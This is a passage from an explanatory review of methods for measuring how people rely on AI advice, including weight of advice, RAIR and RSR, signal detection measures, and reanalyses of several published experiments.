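| 0.25 | 0.88 | 94 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 100 | 175 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 80 | 205 |

As the correlation rises, the less accurate person's answer adds less information and the best weight goes up. At 0.5, the person can do no better than adopt the AI's number. Above that, the best weight is greater than 1. With a correlation of 0.8, for example, a person who is 20 too high can expect the AI to be about 8 too high, so the best answer is past the AI's number, further from the person's own. A researcher who trims weights above 1 down to 1 would hide this behaviour. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5 for any correlation below 1.

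This assumes that neither side is biased. If either is, the same formula works with average squared errors in place of the variances and the average product of the two errors in place of the covariance. Researchers who know the true answers can calculate these averages from the first answers and the advice. Participants usually can't, because they don't know how accurate either side is.

People seem to adjust their estimates too little towards advice, even when they know how good they and the adviser are. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which people gave too much weight to their own judgement after the researchers had told them this. The error was particularly large with the best advisers. Part of the reason people underweight advice is that they make an exception for the case in front of them, even though they accept that the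 adviser knows more in general.

How much such discounting increases error depends on the adviser's accuracy. If the person's and adviser's errors are independent and both have a standard deviation of 20, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 200. A weight of 0.3, typical of the older experiments, gives 232, compared with 400 without advice. With the more accurate AI from the earlier example, a weight of 0.3 gives 205, while the best weight gives 80.

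Bayesian models of advice taking use the same arithmetic to describe what people believe. In these models, a person treats their first answer and the advice as two pieces of evidence and gives more weight to the more precise one. A researcher can therefore use the weight a person gives the advice to infer how accurate they think the AI is. For example, someone who moves halfway to the advice, and assumes the two errors are independent, is acting as though the AI were as accurate as they are. This inference holds only if people combine evidence in this way. In the simplest Bayesian model, the weight doesn't depend on how far the advice is from the person's first answer. However, *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people gave less weight to advice that was further from their own opinion. A model in which the person is unsure of the adviser's quality can produce this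 pattern, because a very distant number is a reason to doubt the adviser.

### Preferring human advice without following it more

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes used revisions of this kind to compare what people say about AI advice with what they do. Their three experiments, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, had more than 1,250 participants. According to the journalist Antipov's *Ненавидите нейросети?* (2026), participants first said whether they would rather take financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then decided how much to invest, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. Real money depended on the outcome. In all three experiments, AI advice moved people about as much as human advice did. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more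 likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less receptive to the AI's recommendations.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a conference poster (Musso, 2023), reports two experiments that appear to be the first two of the three. In one, 138 people played 32 rounds of the investment game, and in the other, another 578 played 26 rounds. The average weight of advice was 0.43. The average preference was 56.8 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human one), not far above the indifference point of 50.

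A preference this mild makes it less surprising that human and AI advice had similar effects. Participants with strong preferences gave more weight to the adviser they preferred, whether human or AI. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024) also found this for all 716 people together. The similar averages for human and AI advice therefore partly conceal some influence of preferences. People's intentions to follow advice from each source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between the sources did.

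Other experiments on financial advice had different results. In a master's thesis at the London School of Economics with 384 participants, Roberts found that people gave more weight to investment advice labelled as human, but only when the adviser recommended investing less than they had planned. A single average over recommendations to invest more and to invest less would have missed this. In a field experiment with bank customers, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), people followed AI-based advice more when a human adviser was involved. The researchers attributed this largely to the emotional appeal of having a person there, since customers' views of the advice's quality did not explain the increase.

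Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found the opposite in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Their participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers paid to promote a fund had significantly less effect. But a chatbot may argue differently from a person, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the source from that of the message. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same number as advice.

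People can also rate AI advice more highly than human advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet average donations did not differ between the three groups. The conversations may still have influenced individuals, because some people may have given more afterwards and others less. Detecting this requires asking each person how much they would give before the conversation as well as after it.

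Musso and Kappes found that AI advice can still influence people who dislike it. They recorded a first answer for every investment but did not test how good the recommendations were. Whether a weight of 0.43 was too high or too low for these investors depends on how accurate they and their advisers were.

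## How is reliance split by whether the AI was right?

The simplest way to find out whether people follow an AI at the right times is to calculate the agreement rate twice, once for the cases where the AI was right and once for those where it was wrong:

Right advice followed = final answers that match right advice ÷ all cases with right advice

Wrong advice followed = final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all cases with wrong advice

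The ideal scores are 100% and 0%. Neither formula needs a first answer, so researchers can use this split with a concurrent design. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. The AI's advice was right on six questions and wrong on four. People who saw only the AI's answer followed right advice 62.5% of the time, compared with 89.2% for people who also saw an explanation written by a language model. When the advice was wrong, people both rejected it and chose the right answer 27.5% of the time without the explanation and 47.5% with it.

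### Influence or coincidence?

Schemmer and colleagues object that the split doesn't separate the AI's influence from coincidental agreement. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the person alone gets 80 right and the AI gets 90. If this person never looks at the advice, their answers still match it in 72 of the 90 cases where it is right and in 2 of the 10 where it is wrong. These rates, 80% and 20%, look like those of someone who judges advice well. Someone who gets 60 cases right alone and also ignores the AI would score 60% and 40%. So the split partly measures how good people are at the task.

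The objection is also ethical. Schemmer and colleagues argue that when a final answer is wrong, it matters whether the AI's advice misled someone who could have solved the case or the person could not have solved it anyway.

A comparison group without AI partly solves the problem. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 100 people tried to complete abstract visual patterns, and the 20 who had no AI got 24.6% right. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its probabilities for every option chose the right answer 37.5% of the time. Not all of them caught an error by the AI, since some would have solved those puzzles alone. People who saw a written explanation chose the right answer only 16.2% of the time when the AI was wrong. That is below 24.6%, so the explanations may have led some people away from right answers. The evidence is weak because the 24.6% covers all ten puzzles rather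 than the four with wrong advice, and the differences between presentation formats were not statistically significant.

Even with a perfect comparison group, researchers would learn only the net effect on the group. If wrong advice misled ten people and prompted another ten to think harder and find the right answer, the net effect would be zero.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

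Schemmer and colleagues' solution is to ask for a first answer and count only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right, but not both. They first proposed this in a workshop paper, *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022). It gives two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected by adopting right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

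RSR = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both range from 0% to 100%, and higher is better. In the 100-case example, 18 cases count towards RAIR and 8 towards RSR. The table applies both approaches to the people from the earlier section on agreement rate and switch fraction.

| What the person does in the 26 disagreements | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | RAIR | RSR |
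|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Switches 13 times, always to right advice | 94% | 20% | 72% | 100% |
| Switches 13 times, 8 of them to wrong advice | 86% | 100% | 28% | 0% |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The person who never looks at the advice now has a RAIR of 0%, and so would the less able person who ignores it. The two people who switch 13 times have the same agreement rate and switch fraction, but they differ greatly from each other in both RAIR and RSR.

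Cases where the person and the AI initially agree are excluded because they cannot show whom the person relied on. If a person corrects a mistake that the AI also made, Schemmer and colleagues call this collaboration rather than reliance, although it can contribute to complementary performance.

One reason to keep the two measures separate instead of averaging them is that an explanation might improve one and not the other. To raise their RAIR, people have to accept something they did not know. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a child who has seen only big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. If an AI labels the animal a dog and highlights its face, the child may learn that small dogs exist. To raise their RSR, people have to notice that the AI has made a mistake.

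### Three sets of names

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes how three groups of researchers label the eight patterns of right and wrong answers. The "traditional" view ignores the person's first answer. The "appropriateness" view comes from Schemmer and colleagues. The "dominance" view comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which examines a technology's influence on human judgement, whether good or bad.

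| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
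| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |

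In the first row, a person corrects a mistake by taking right advice, which is what the AI's designers hoped for, yet the dominance label is, confusingly, "beneficial over-reliance". In the dominance names, the adjective shows whether the final answer was right, and the noun shows what the person did: "over-reliance" means switching to the AI's answer, "self-reliance" means keeping one's own answer against the AI's, and "under-reliance" means abandoning an answer that the AI shared. These names are consistent with each other, but most other researchers use "over-reliance" only for a mistake.

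Suppose the person in the 100-case example takes the right advice in 15 of the 18 cases and rejects the wrong advice in 5 of the 8. On the traditional view, this person over-relied 5 times, 3 times by giving up a right answer and twice by keeping a mistake that the AI shared. On the appropriateness view, they over-relied 3 times. On the dominance view, they over-relied 18 times, and 15 of those were beneficial.

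Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

### What highlighting did in the hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment was an early test of RAIR and RSR. They analysed 199 of the 200 participants, excluding one who failed a check.

| | AI's verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words | p-value |
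|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% | 0.05 |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% | 0.54 |

The researchers conclude that highlighting helped people accept right advice, and that this was not just a general increase in following the AI, because such an increase would also have lowered RSR significantly. The second claim is stronger than the data allow. The 95% confidence interval for the change in RSR, calculated from the reported test statistics, runs from about −10 to +5 percentage points, so RSR could have fallen by 9 points, as much as RAIR rose. The true change would have to be about 11 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The averages do look better with highlighting, since the gap between the shares of right and wrong advice that people switched to grew from 1.5 to 8.3 points. But the evidence that RAIR increased is also borderline, with a confidence interval from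 about 0 to 19 points.

Neither group achieved complementary performance, which is Schemmer and colleagues' test of appropriate reliance. Participants without highlighting corrected about 30% of the mistakes that right advice could have corrected, and gave up about 28% of the right answers that wrong advice contradicted. Their accuracy fell by 1.6 points because their initial answers on these reviews were more accurate than the AI's, so they had more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct. Participants with highlighting corrected 39% of such mistakes and gave up 31% of such right answers, and their accuracy rose by 2.5 points.

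The difference between these two changes was statistically significant (p = 0.02), although the rise in the highlighting group was not significant by itself. The researchers' written definition only required the group to score higher than both the participants alone and the AI alone, which it did. The group failed because the researchers also required the improvement to be statistically significant. The same 2.5-point improvement might have passed with more participants.

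Casolin and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction in an experiment with images, though it was not significant. They asked 274 people to name the species of bird in 12 photographs, with an AI that was right on seven. RAIR was 41.1% when people saw only the AI's answer and 33.1% when they also saw highlights on the parts of the photograph that most influenced it. Casolin and colleagues suggest that the effect of explanations may depend on whether the task uses text or images and on the number of possible answers.

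### The same behaviour can give different switch fractions

When a question has only two possible answers, every disagreement has one right side. If q is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, the person is right in the remaining 1 − q. People switch to the AI's answer in a share of the first group equal to RAIR. In the second group, they switch whenever they fail to keep their right answer, which is a share of 1 − RSR. Adding the two gives the switch fraction:

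Switch fraction = q × RAIR + (1 − q) × (1 − RSR)

For the person who takes right advice 15 times out of 18 and wrong advice 3 times out of 8, q is 18 ÷ 26, or 69%. The formula gives 0.69 × 0.83 + 0.31 × 0.375 = 0.69, which matches a direct count of 18 switches in 26 disagreements.

The switch fraction therefore depends on the AI as well as the person. In the next table, the person's behaviour stays the same, with a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 70%, and only the AI changes. Without the AI, the person gets 80 of 100 cases right, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's.

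| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in 100 cases | Share in which the AI is right (q) | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26 | 69% | 65% |
| 80% | 32 | 50% | 55% |
| 70% | 38 | 37% | 48% |
| 50% | 50 | 20% | 40% |

People respond to right advice the same way in the top and bottom rows, and the same is true of wrong advice. They switch less often with the worse AI only because it gives them more wrong advice. A researcher who compared the two rows by switch fraction alone might wrongly conclude that people had become wary of the worse AI.

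The size of a format's effect can also change with how often the AI is right. With the hotel-review averages, the formula implies that highlighting would raise the switch fraction by about 3 points if the AI were right in 10% of disagreements, and by about 9 points if it were right in 90%. The effect grows because highlighting changed RAIR much more than RSR, and RAIR has more weight in the formula when the AI is usually right.

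These calculations assume that RAIR and RSR stay the same when the AI changes, which may not be true in practice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people use two versions of a tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made it harder for participants to adjust their reliance to the quality of the advice. Although RAIR and RSR are separate from how often an AI is right, they still depend on the kind of mistakes it makes and how easily people can spot them.

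The formula also needs changes when there are more than two options. A person who switches from a right answer to a third option lowers their RSR without following the AI, so 1 − RSR overstates how often people switch to wrong advice. RAIR and RSR also leave out disagreements in which both answers are wrong, while the switch fraction includes them.

### Few cases per person

RAIR and RSR often use only a few of each participant's answers. In the bird experiment, first answers were right about 60% of the time, so a typical participant was wrong on about three of the seven photographs with correct advice and right on three of the five with incorrect advice. With three cases, a person's RAIR can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

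As a result, individual scores vary widely by chance. Among participants who saw the AI's answer alone, RAIR had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Even if they all had the same 41% chance of accepting right advice, scores based on three cases each would have a standard deviation of about 28 points. Chance therefore accounts for more than half of the variance. Group averages are more reliable, but researchers shouldn't use a score like this to classify an individual as relying on AI too much or too little.

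Some participants have no cases of the relevant kind, so their score is 0 ÷ 0. This mostly affects people who are very good or very bad at the task. Someone who identifies 90% of the birds correctly has a 48% chance of correctly identifying all seven birds for which the AI's advice is right, which leaves them without a RAIR. Someone who identifies only 30% has a 17% chance of misidentifying all five birds for which the advice is wrong, which leaves them without an RSR.

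Casolin and colleagues gave such participants a score of 50%, to represent neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. This pulls averages towards 50%. If a tenth of a group has no RSR and the others average 90%, the group's average becomes 86%. If a tenth of each of two groups has no RSR, a real difference of 10 points between the groups shrinks to 9. Leaving these participants out avoids this, but the average RAIR then excludes many of the most able participants.

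Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the cases carefully. If people's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the two measures have equal numbers of cases on average when the share of right advice equals the participants' own accuracy. Suppose each participant judges 16 cases and would get 80% of them right alone. If the AI's advice is right on 8 cases and wrong on 8, each participant has an average of 1.6 cases for RAIR and 6.4 for RSR. If it is right on 13 and wrong on 3, the averages are 2.6 and 2.4. More cases per person would help both measures.

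### Pooling cases

Another way to avoid empty cells is to pool everyone's cases and calculate one RAIR for the whole group, but people who make more mistakes then count for more. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, A and B, who each make one mistake and receive correct advice. A keeps the wrong answer and B switches to the right one, so the pooled RAIR is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. If B instead makes two such mistakes and corrects both, the pooled RAIR rises to 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, although A's own RAIR is still 0% and B's is still 100%.

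Casolin and colleagues say that less accurate participants raise the pooled RAIR. B does, but a less accurate person who never switches would lower it.

A mixed-effects model is a compromise between pooling all cases and giving every person equal weight. It treats each case as one observation and estimates the chance that the person takes the advice. In the simplest version for RAIR, the model is:

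Log-odds of taking right advice = overall average + effect of the presentation format + this person's tendency + this case's tendency

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of taking the advice to the chance of not taking it. The model estimates how much people differ from each other and uses this to pull individual estimates towards the average, most strongly for people with few cases. Someone with no relevant cases adds no information, so the analyst doesn't have to make up a score for them. The last term allows for some cases being harder than others.

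This last term can matter more than differences between people. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) fits a model of this type to 3,840 trials in which participants judged listings with AI advice. Participants hardly differed from each other, but a listing one standard deviation above the average had about 2.5 times the odds of a good outcome. If such differences are ignored, the peculiarities of a few cases could look like an effect of the format. The paper also states that its design could reliably detect overall effects of about 3.7 percentage points, so smaller effects may exist even if the results are not significant. The same caution applies to the hotel-review result for RSR.

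*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) used both individual scores and trial-level models. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed a made-up disease from images of invented creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. Johnson told some participants that the disease was life-threatening and tied a larger bonus to their accuracy. On the simple split, these participants followed wrong advice significantly more often than the others. Their median RSR was also lower (33% vs. 42%), but this difference just missed significance (p = 0.054).

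The trial-level model could include the time a person took over each decision. When stakes were low, each additional standard deviation of time was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice. This relationship disappeared when stakes were high, where the model multiplies the odds ratio of 3.09 by 0.32, giving about 1. These figures don't support Johnson's summary that people under high stakes increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer. The experiment also didn't control how long people took, so they may have been slow just because an image was difficult.

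Johnson's participants switched answers much more readily than those in the other experiments. Their median RAIR was above 60% and their median RSR was at most 42%, whereas the hotel-review participants mostly kept their first answers, right or wrong. One possible reason is that Johnson collected first answers in a separate round and showed the images again later, in a different order, with the AI's advice. Participants therefore had no recent answer to defend, and some may have answered differently the second time even without the advice.

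In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza and colleagues pooled results from six sets of medical decisions. The odds ratios they report correspond to a RAIR of roughly 33% to 36% and an RSR of 82% to 86%. These are ranges because the paper's text and table give different pooled values. When the AI was wrong, these clinicians kept their first answers even more often, on average, than the hotel-review participants did. But the studies differ so much that the average describes few of them. In the spinal X-ray study, for example, doctors accepted most of the correct advice that contradicted them.

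### Do odds ratios solve the problem of small samples?

Campagner and colleagues argue that their odds ratios, such as the self-anchoring measure described earlier, should be more precise than RAIR and RSR because they use all cases. For wrong advice, they use a counterpart called automation bias:

Automation bias = odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice ÷ odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice

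A person who gives up 3 right answers and keeps 5 in 100 cases has an automation bias of (3 ÷ 97) ÷ (5 ÷ 95), or 0.59. A value of 1 means the person gave up right answers as often as they kept them, which is an RSR of 50%. Campagner and colleagues write that a value of 1 corresponds to an RSR of 0%, but their formula divides by zero when the RSR is 0%.

The larger sample adds almost no precision. Cabitza and colleagues estimate the variance of the logarithm of this measure by adding up the reciprocals of the four counts:

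1/3 + 1/97 + 1/5 + 1/95 = 0.55

The counts of 3 and 5, which also determine RSR, contribute 0.53 of this. Only collecting more cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong would make the estimate much more precise. Casolin and colleagues chose RAIR and RSR over the odds ratios because both approaches capture the same effects and the percentages are easier to interpret.

### Weighing one measure against the other

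RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions, and their definitions give no way to weigh one against the other. In the bird experiment, participants who saw similar photographs from the AI's training data as an explanation had a higher RAIR than those who saw only the AI's answer (49.0% vs. 41.1%), but a lower RSR (79.3% vs. 88.8%).

If accuracy is all that matters, the number of cases of each kind provides the exchange rate:

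Right answers gained = RAIR × mistakes that right advice could correct − (1 − RSR) × right answers that wrong advice contradicts

This assumes that people do not change answers the AI agrees with. In the bird experiment, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the example photographs and 7.2 points without them. The 100-case example has 18 mistakes to correct and 8 right answers to lose. At the bird experiment's rates, people would do slightly better with the photographs, gaining 7.2 right answers instead of 6.5. If the AI got only 70 cases right, there would be 14 mistakes to correct and 24 right answers to lose, and people would do worse with the photographs, gaining 1.9 right answers instead of 3.1.

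Schemmer and colleagues use similar arithmetic to work out when a person with an AI does better than the AI alone. The right answers that the person saves from wrong advice must outnumber the mistakes that the person keeps against right advice:

RSR × right answers that wrong advice contradicts > (1 − RAIR) × mistakes that right advice could correct

This agrees with the earlier totals, where a person who saved 5 right answers beat the AI if they kept 3 mistakes but not if they kept 6.

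Accuracy isn't always the right standard. In cancer screening, a missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test, so abandoning a correct cancer diagnosis is worse than abandoning a correct all-clear, but RSR counts both the same. Researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR separately for each type of case and weight each error by the harm it does, though splitting the cases leaves even fewer for each estimate.

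Several researchers have proposed a single score instead. Bo and colleagues combine the two rates into a ratio. Cabitza and colleagues use the share of all cases that they count as appropriate, including the changes in confidence described earlier. Their pooled score for the six sets of medical decisions is 0.28. For the ECG study, they report a score of 0.17, but Campagner and colleagues report 0.52, although both papers describe the same study and give the same formula. Readers can't tell from the single score which part of the count changed. Separate figures for RAIR and RSR would make such a discrepancy much easier to trace.

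### Mistakes that the AI confirms

RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the person's initial answer and the AI's advice are both wrong. The 100-case example has only two of these, but a real experiment can have many more. If the hotel-review participants were about equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, they and the AI would both have been wrong on 3 or 4 of the 16 reviews. Both would have been right on about 4 others, so the two measures would have used only about half of the data.

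An AI's agreement may stop people from finding their own mistakes. Suppose people correct 20% of their mistakes when they review a case again without AI, but only 5% when an AI has agreed with the mistake. The AI would be causing harm that neither RAIR nor RSR would show. The simple split counts these cases, but it mixes this effect with coincidence. To measure the effect, researchers need to report how often people correct mistakes that the AI shared, and compare that rate with the correction rate in a group that answers twice without advice.

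Unlike Schemmer and colleagues, Bo and colleagues include cases where the person and the AI make different mistakes. They count a switch to the AI's answer as over-reliance if it doesn't improve the answer, so replacing one wrong answer with another equally bad one lowers their version of RSR.

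## Do people tell good advice from bad, or just follow it more?

A presentation format can raise RAIR by helping people recognise right advice, or by making them more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for instance, more detailed output made people follow an AI's advice more without making them better at spotting its errors. Researchers can't tell these effects apart using RAIR alone, and it is hard to judge by eye whether a fall in RSR outweighs a rise in RAIR.

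Signal detection theory can measure people's ability to tell good advice from bad separately from their overall tendency to follow advice. Researchers developed it for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a noisy radar screen. An operator who reports every flicker will miss no aircraft but raise many false alarms, while a cautious operator will raise few false alarms but miss some aircraft. Their hit rates differ even if they are equally good at telling aircraft from noise.

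With AI advice, right advice is the signal, and accepting it is a hit. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. For questions with two options, and counting only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI:

Hit rate = RAIR

False alarm rate = 1 − RSR

The simplest measure of discrimination is the rate at which people accept right advice minus the rate at which they accept wrong advice, which equals RAIR + RSR − 1. It is zero when people accept both equally often.

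The theory also assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less believable to a person, who accepts it if its believability passes a cut-off. Across cases, the believability of right advice follows a bell curve. Wrong advice has its own curve with the same spread, but a lower average if the person can tell right advice from wrong at all. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages.

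d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A positive c means the person is reluctant to accept advice, and a negative c means they accept it readily.

In the earlier 100-case example, the person took right advice 15 times out of 18 and wrong advice 3 times out of 8, which gives a d′ of 0.97 − (−0.32) = 1.29 and a c of −0.32. If this person compared one piece of right advice with one piece of wrong advice, the right one would seem more believable about 82% of the time. With a d′ of 0, that figure would be 50%.

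### Stubbornness in the hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c for their hotel-review experiment, but both follow from their published averages.

| | AI's verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Wrong advice adopted (1 − RSR) | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| Plain difference | 1.5 points | 8.3 points |
| d′ | 0.04 | 0.23 |
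| c | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Participants in the group without highlighting had an RSR of 71.9%, but they also rejected 70.4% of the right advice that contradicted them. They would have scored about the same by keeping their own answer at random in seven out of ten cases. Their high RSR therefore reflects stubbornness and almost no ability to recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign of that ability.

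With highlighting, people were a little better at telling good advice from bad and also more willing to accept advice. Neither change is certain, because the published rates have standard errors of about 3 percentage points. If the errors in the two rates are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.52 for the rise in d′ and from about 0 to 0.33 for the fall in c.

The two groups' changes in accuracy differed significantly, by about 4 points, which is better evidence that judgement improved. Only half of the advice was right, so following more of it could not have produced this difference. Even so, a d′ of 0.23 is low, since it means that right advice would seem more believable than wrong advice only about 56% of the time.

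In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, showing similar photographs as an explanation seems to have made people follow advice more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Based on the averages given earlier, c fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and d′ from 0.99 to 0.79. These values are approximate because 1 − RSR overstates acceptance of wrong advice when there are more than two options. The fall in RSR is fairly well supported. Casolin and colleagues estimate that RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 points lower for people whose explanations included examples than for those with no explanation.

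### Why the plain difference can mislead

The plain difference is easier to understand than d′, but it can change when people become more willing to accept advice, even if their ability to judge it stays the same. The table shows this for a person whose d′ stays at 1.

| Criterion (c) | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (very reluctant) | 16% | 2% | 14 points |
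| 1 | 31% | 7% | 24 points |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| −1 (very willing) | 93% | 69% | 24 points |

If a new format moved participants from the first row to the third, the plain difference would almost triple. A researcher might conclude that the format had taught people to recognise the AI's errors.

Research on logical reasoning had a similar problem. When people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, they are more likely to accept one they already believe. For about three decades, researchers thought believable conclusions also made people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, because the raw difference in acceptance rates between the two was smaller for these conclusions. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants using signal detection models. They found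 that believability generally affected how willing people were to accept an argument but not how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones, though this varied between individuals.

The plain difference is still useful for measuring results. If an experiment has equal numbers of cases where right advice could correct a person's mistake and cases where wrong advice could replace a person's right answer, the gain in accuracy is proportional to the plain difference. A person with a d′ of 1 who rejects nearly all advice gains little accuracy from being able to tell good advice from bad.

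### Evidence from ten datasets

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used this approach to reanalyse ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes, judging news headlines and predicting re-arrest. When advice contradicted their own answer, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so people were slightly able to tell right advice from wrong and were reluctant to change their answers.

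Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with an alternative in which a person and an AI answer independently and, if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. They simulated the alternative by combining the AI's answers with those of people who had worked without AI. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people advice, by 4.45 percentage points in the pooled data, though the difference was negligible for beer reviews. But it needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

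The second person, an independent tie-breaker, sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 for people who saw advice. The main difference is in c, which is −0.31 instead of 0.63. On average, the tie-breakers did better mostly because they sided with the AI more often.

The next table shows how much accuracy each kind of behaviour would add. In the pooled data, right advice contradicted people in 21% of all cases and wrong advice in 13%. The gains are rough estimates because they come from combining ten very different datasets.

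| Response to contradicting advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Right answers gained per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 | 4.5 |
| Independent tie-breakers | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 | 8.0 |
| Same reluctance, better discrimination | 45% | 13% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 7.7 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | undefined | undefined | 8.0 |

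People who saw advice could have gained about as much by accepting it more readily as by more than doubling their d′. These averages fit Berger and colleagues' fuller conclusion, that people both discriminate poorly and use too little advice, better than the explanation in their abstract, which attributes the poor results of AI advice to weak discrimination.

Which problem matters more depends on the task. In a dataset of fake and genuine hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. People discriminated poorly, but Berger and colleagues calculate that they could have matched or beaten the independent method just by taking more advice. In the book-review dataset, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's criterion was already close to neutral there, and only a large improvement in discrimination would have closed the gap.

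Explanations did not consistently help with either problem. Berger and colleagues examined another 50,390 decisions from 16 conditions in which people saw explanations or other information about the AI, and found no clear overall pattern in d′ or c. Less able people also did not systematically accept more advice than more able people, although they had more to gain from it.

### Estimating acceptance without a first answer

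For six of the datasets, Berger and colleagues could compare the same person's answers with and without AI. The other four had different people in each condition, so nobody knew which participants had initially disagreed with the AI. For these, the researchers estimated the acceptance rate for each case from a control group:

Acceptance = (share matching the AI with advice − share matching it without) ÷ share contradicting it without

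Suppose 40% of the control group gives the same answer as the AI, compared with 55% of the people who see its advice. The advice has raised agreement by 15 percentage points out of a possible 60, so the estimated acceptance rate is 25%. The researchers calculated this rate separately for right and wrong advice and averaged over cases. The method makes it possible to estimate d′ in a concurrent design but, like any comparison with a control group, it measures only net changes.

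If everyone in the control group already agreed with the AI, a case had no usable acceptance rate because there was nobody to persuade. Berger and colleagues set acceptance to zero in these cases, which treats missing information as rejection. If four cases each have an acceptance rate of 40% and a fifth has no disagreement, the average drops to 32%. Unanimous agreement is probably more common when the AI is right, so this rule may make people look more stubborn and less discerning than they were.

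The researchers also set the rate to zero when people with advice matched the AI less often than the control group did, which pushes the estimates the other way. If advice has no effect, but chance differences between the groups produce rates of 20% in half of the cases and −20% in the other half, this rule raises the average from its true value of zero to 10%. The net effect of the two rules on d′ is unclear.

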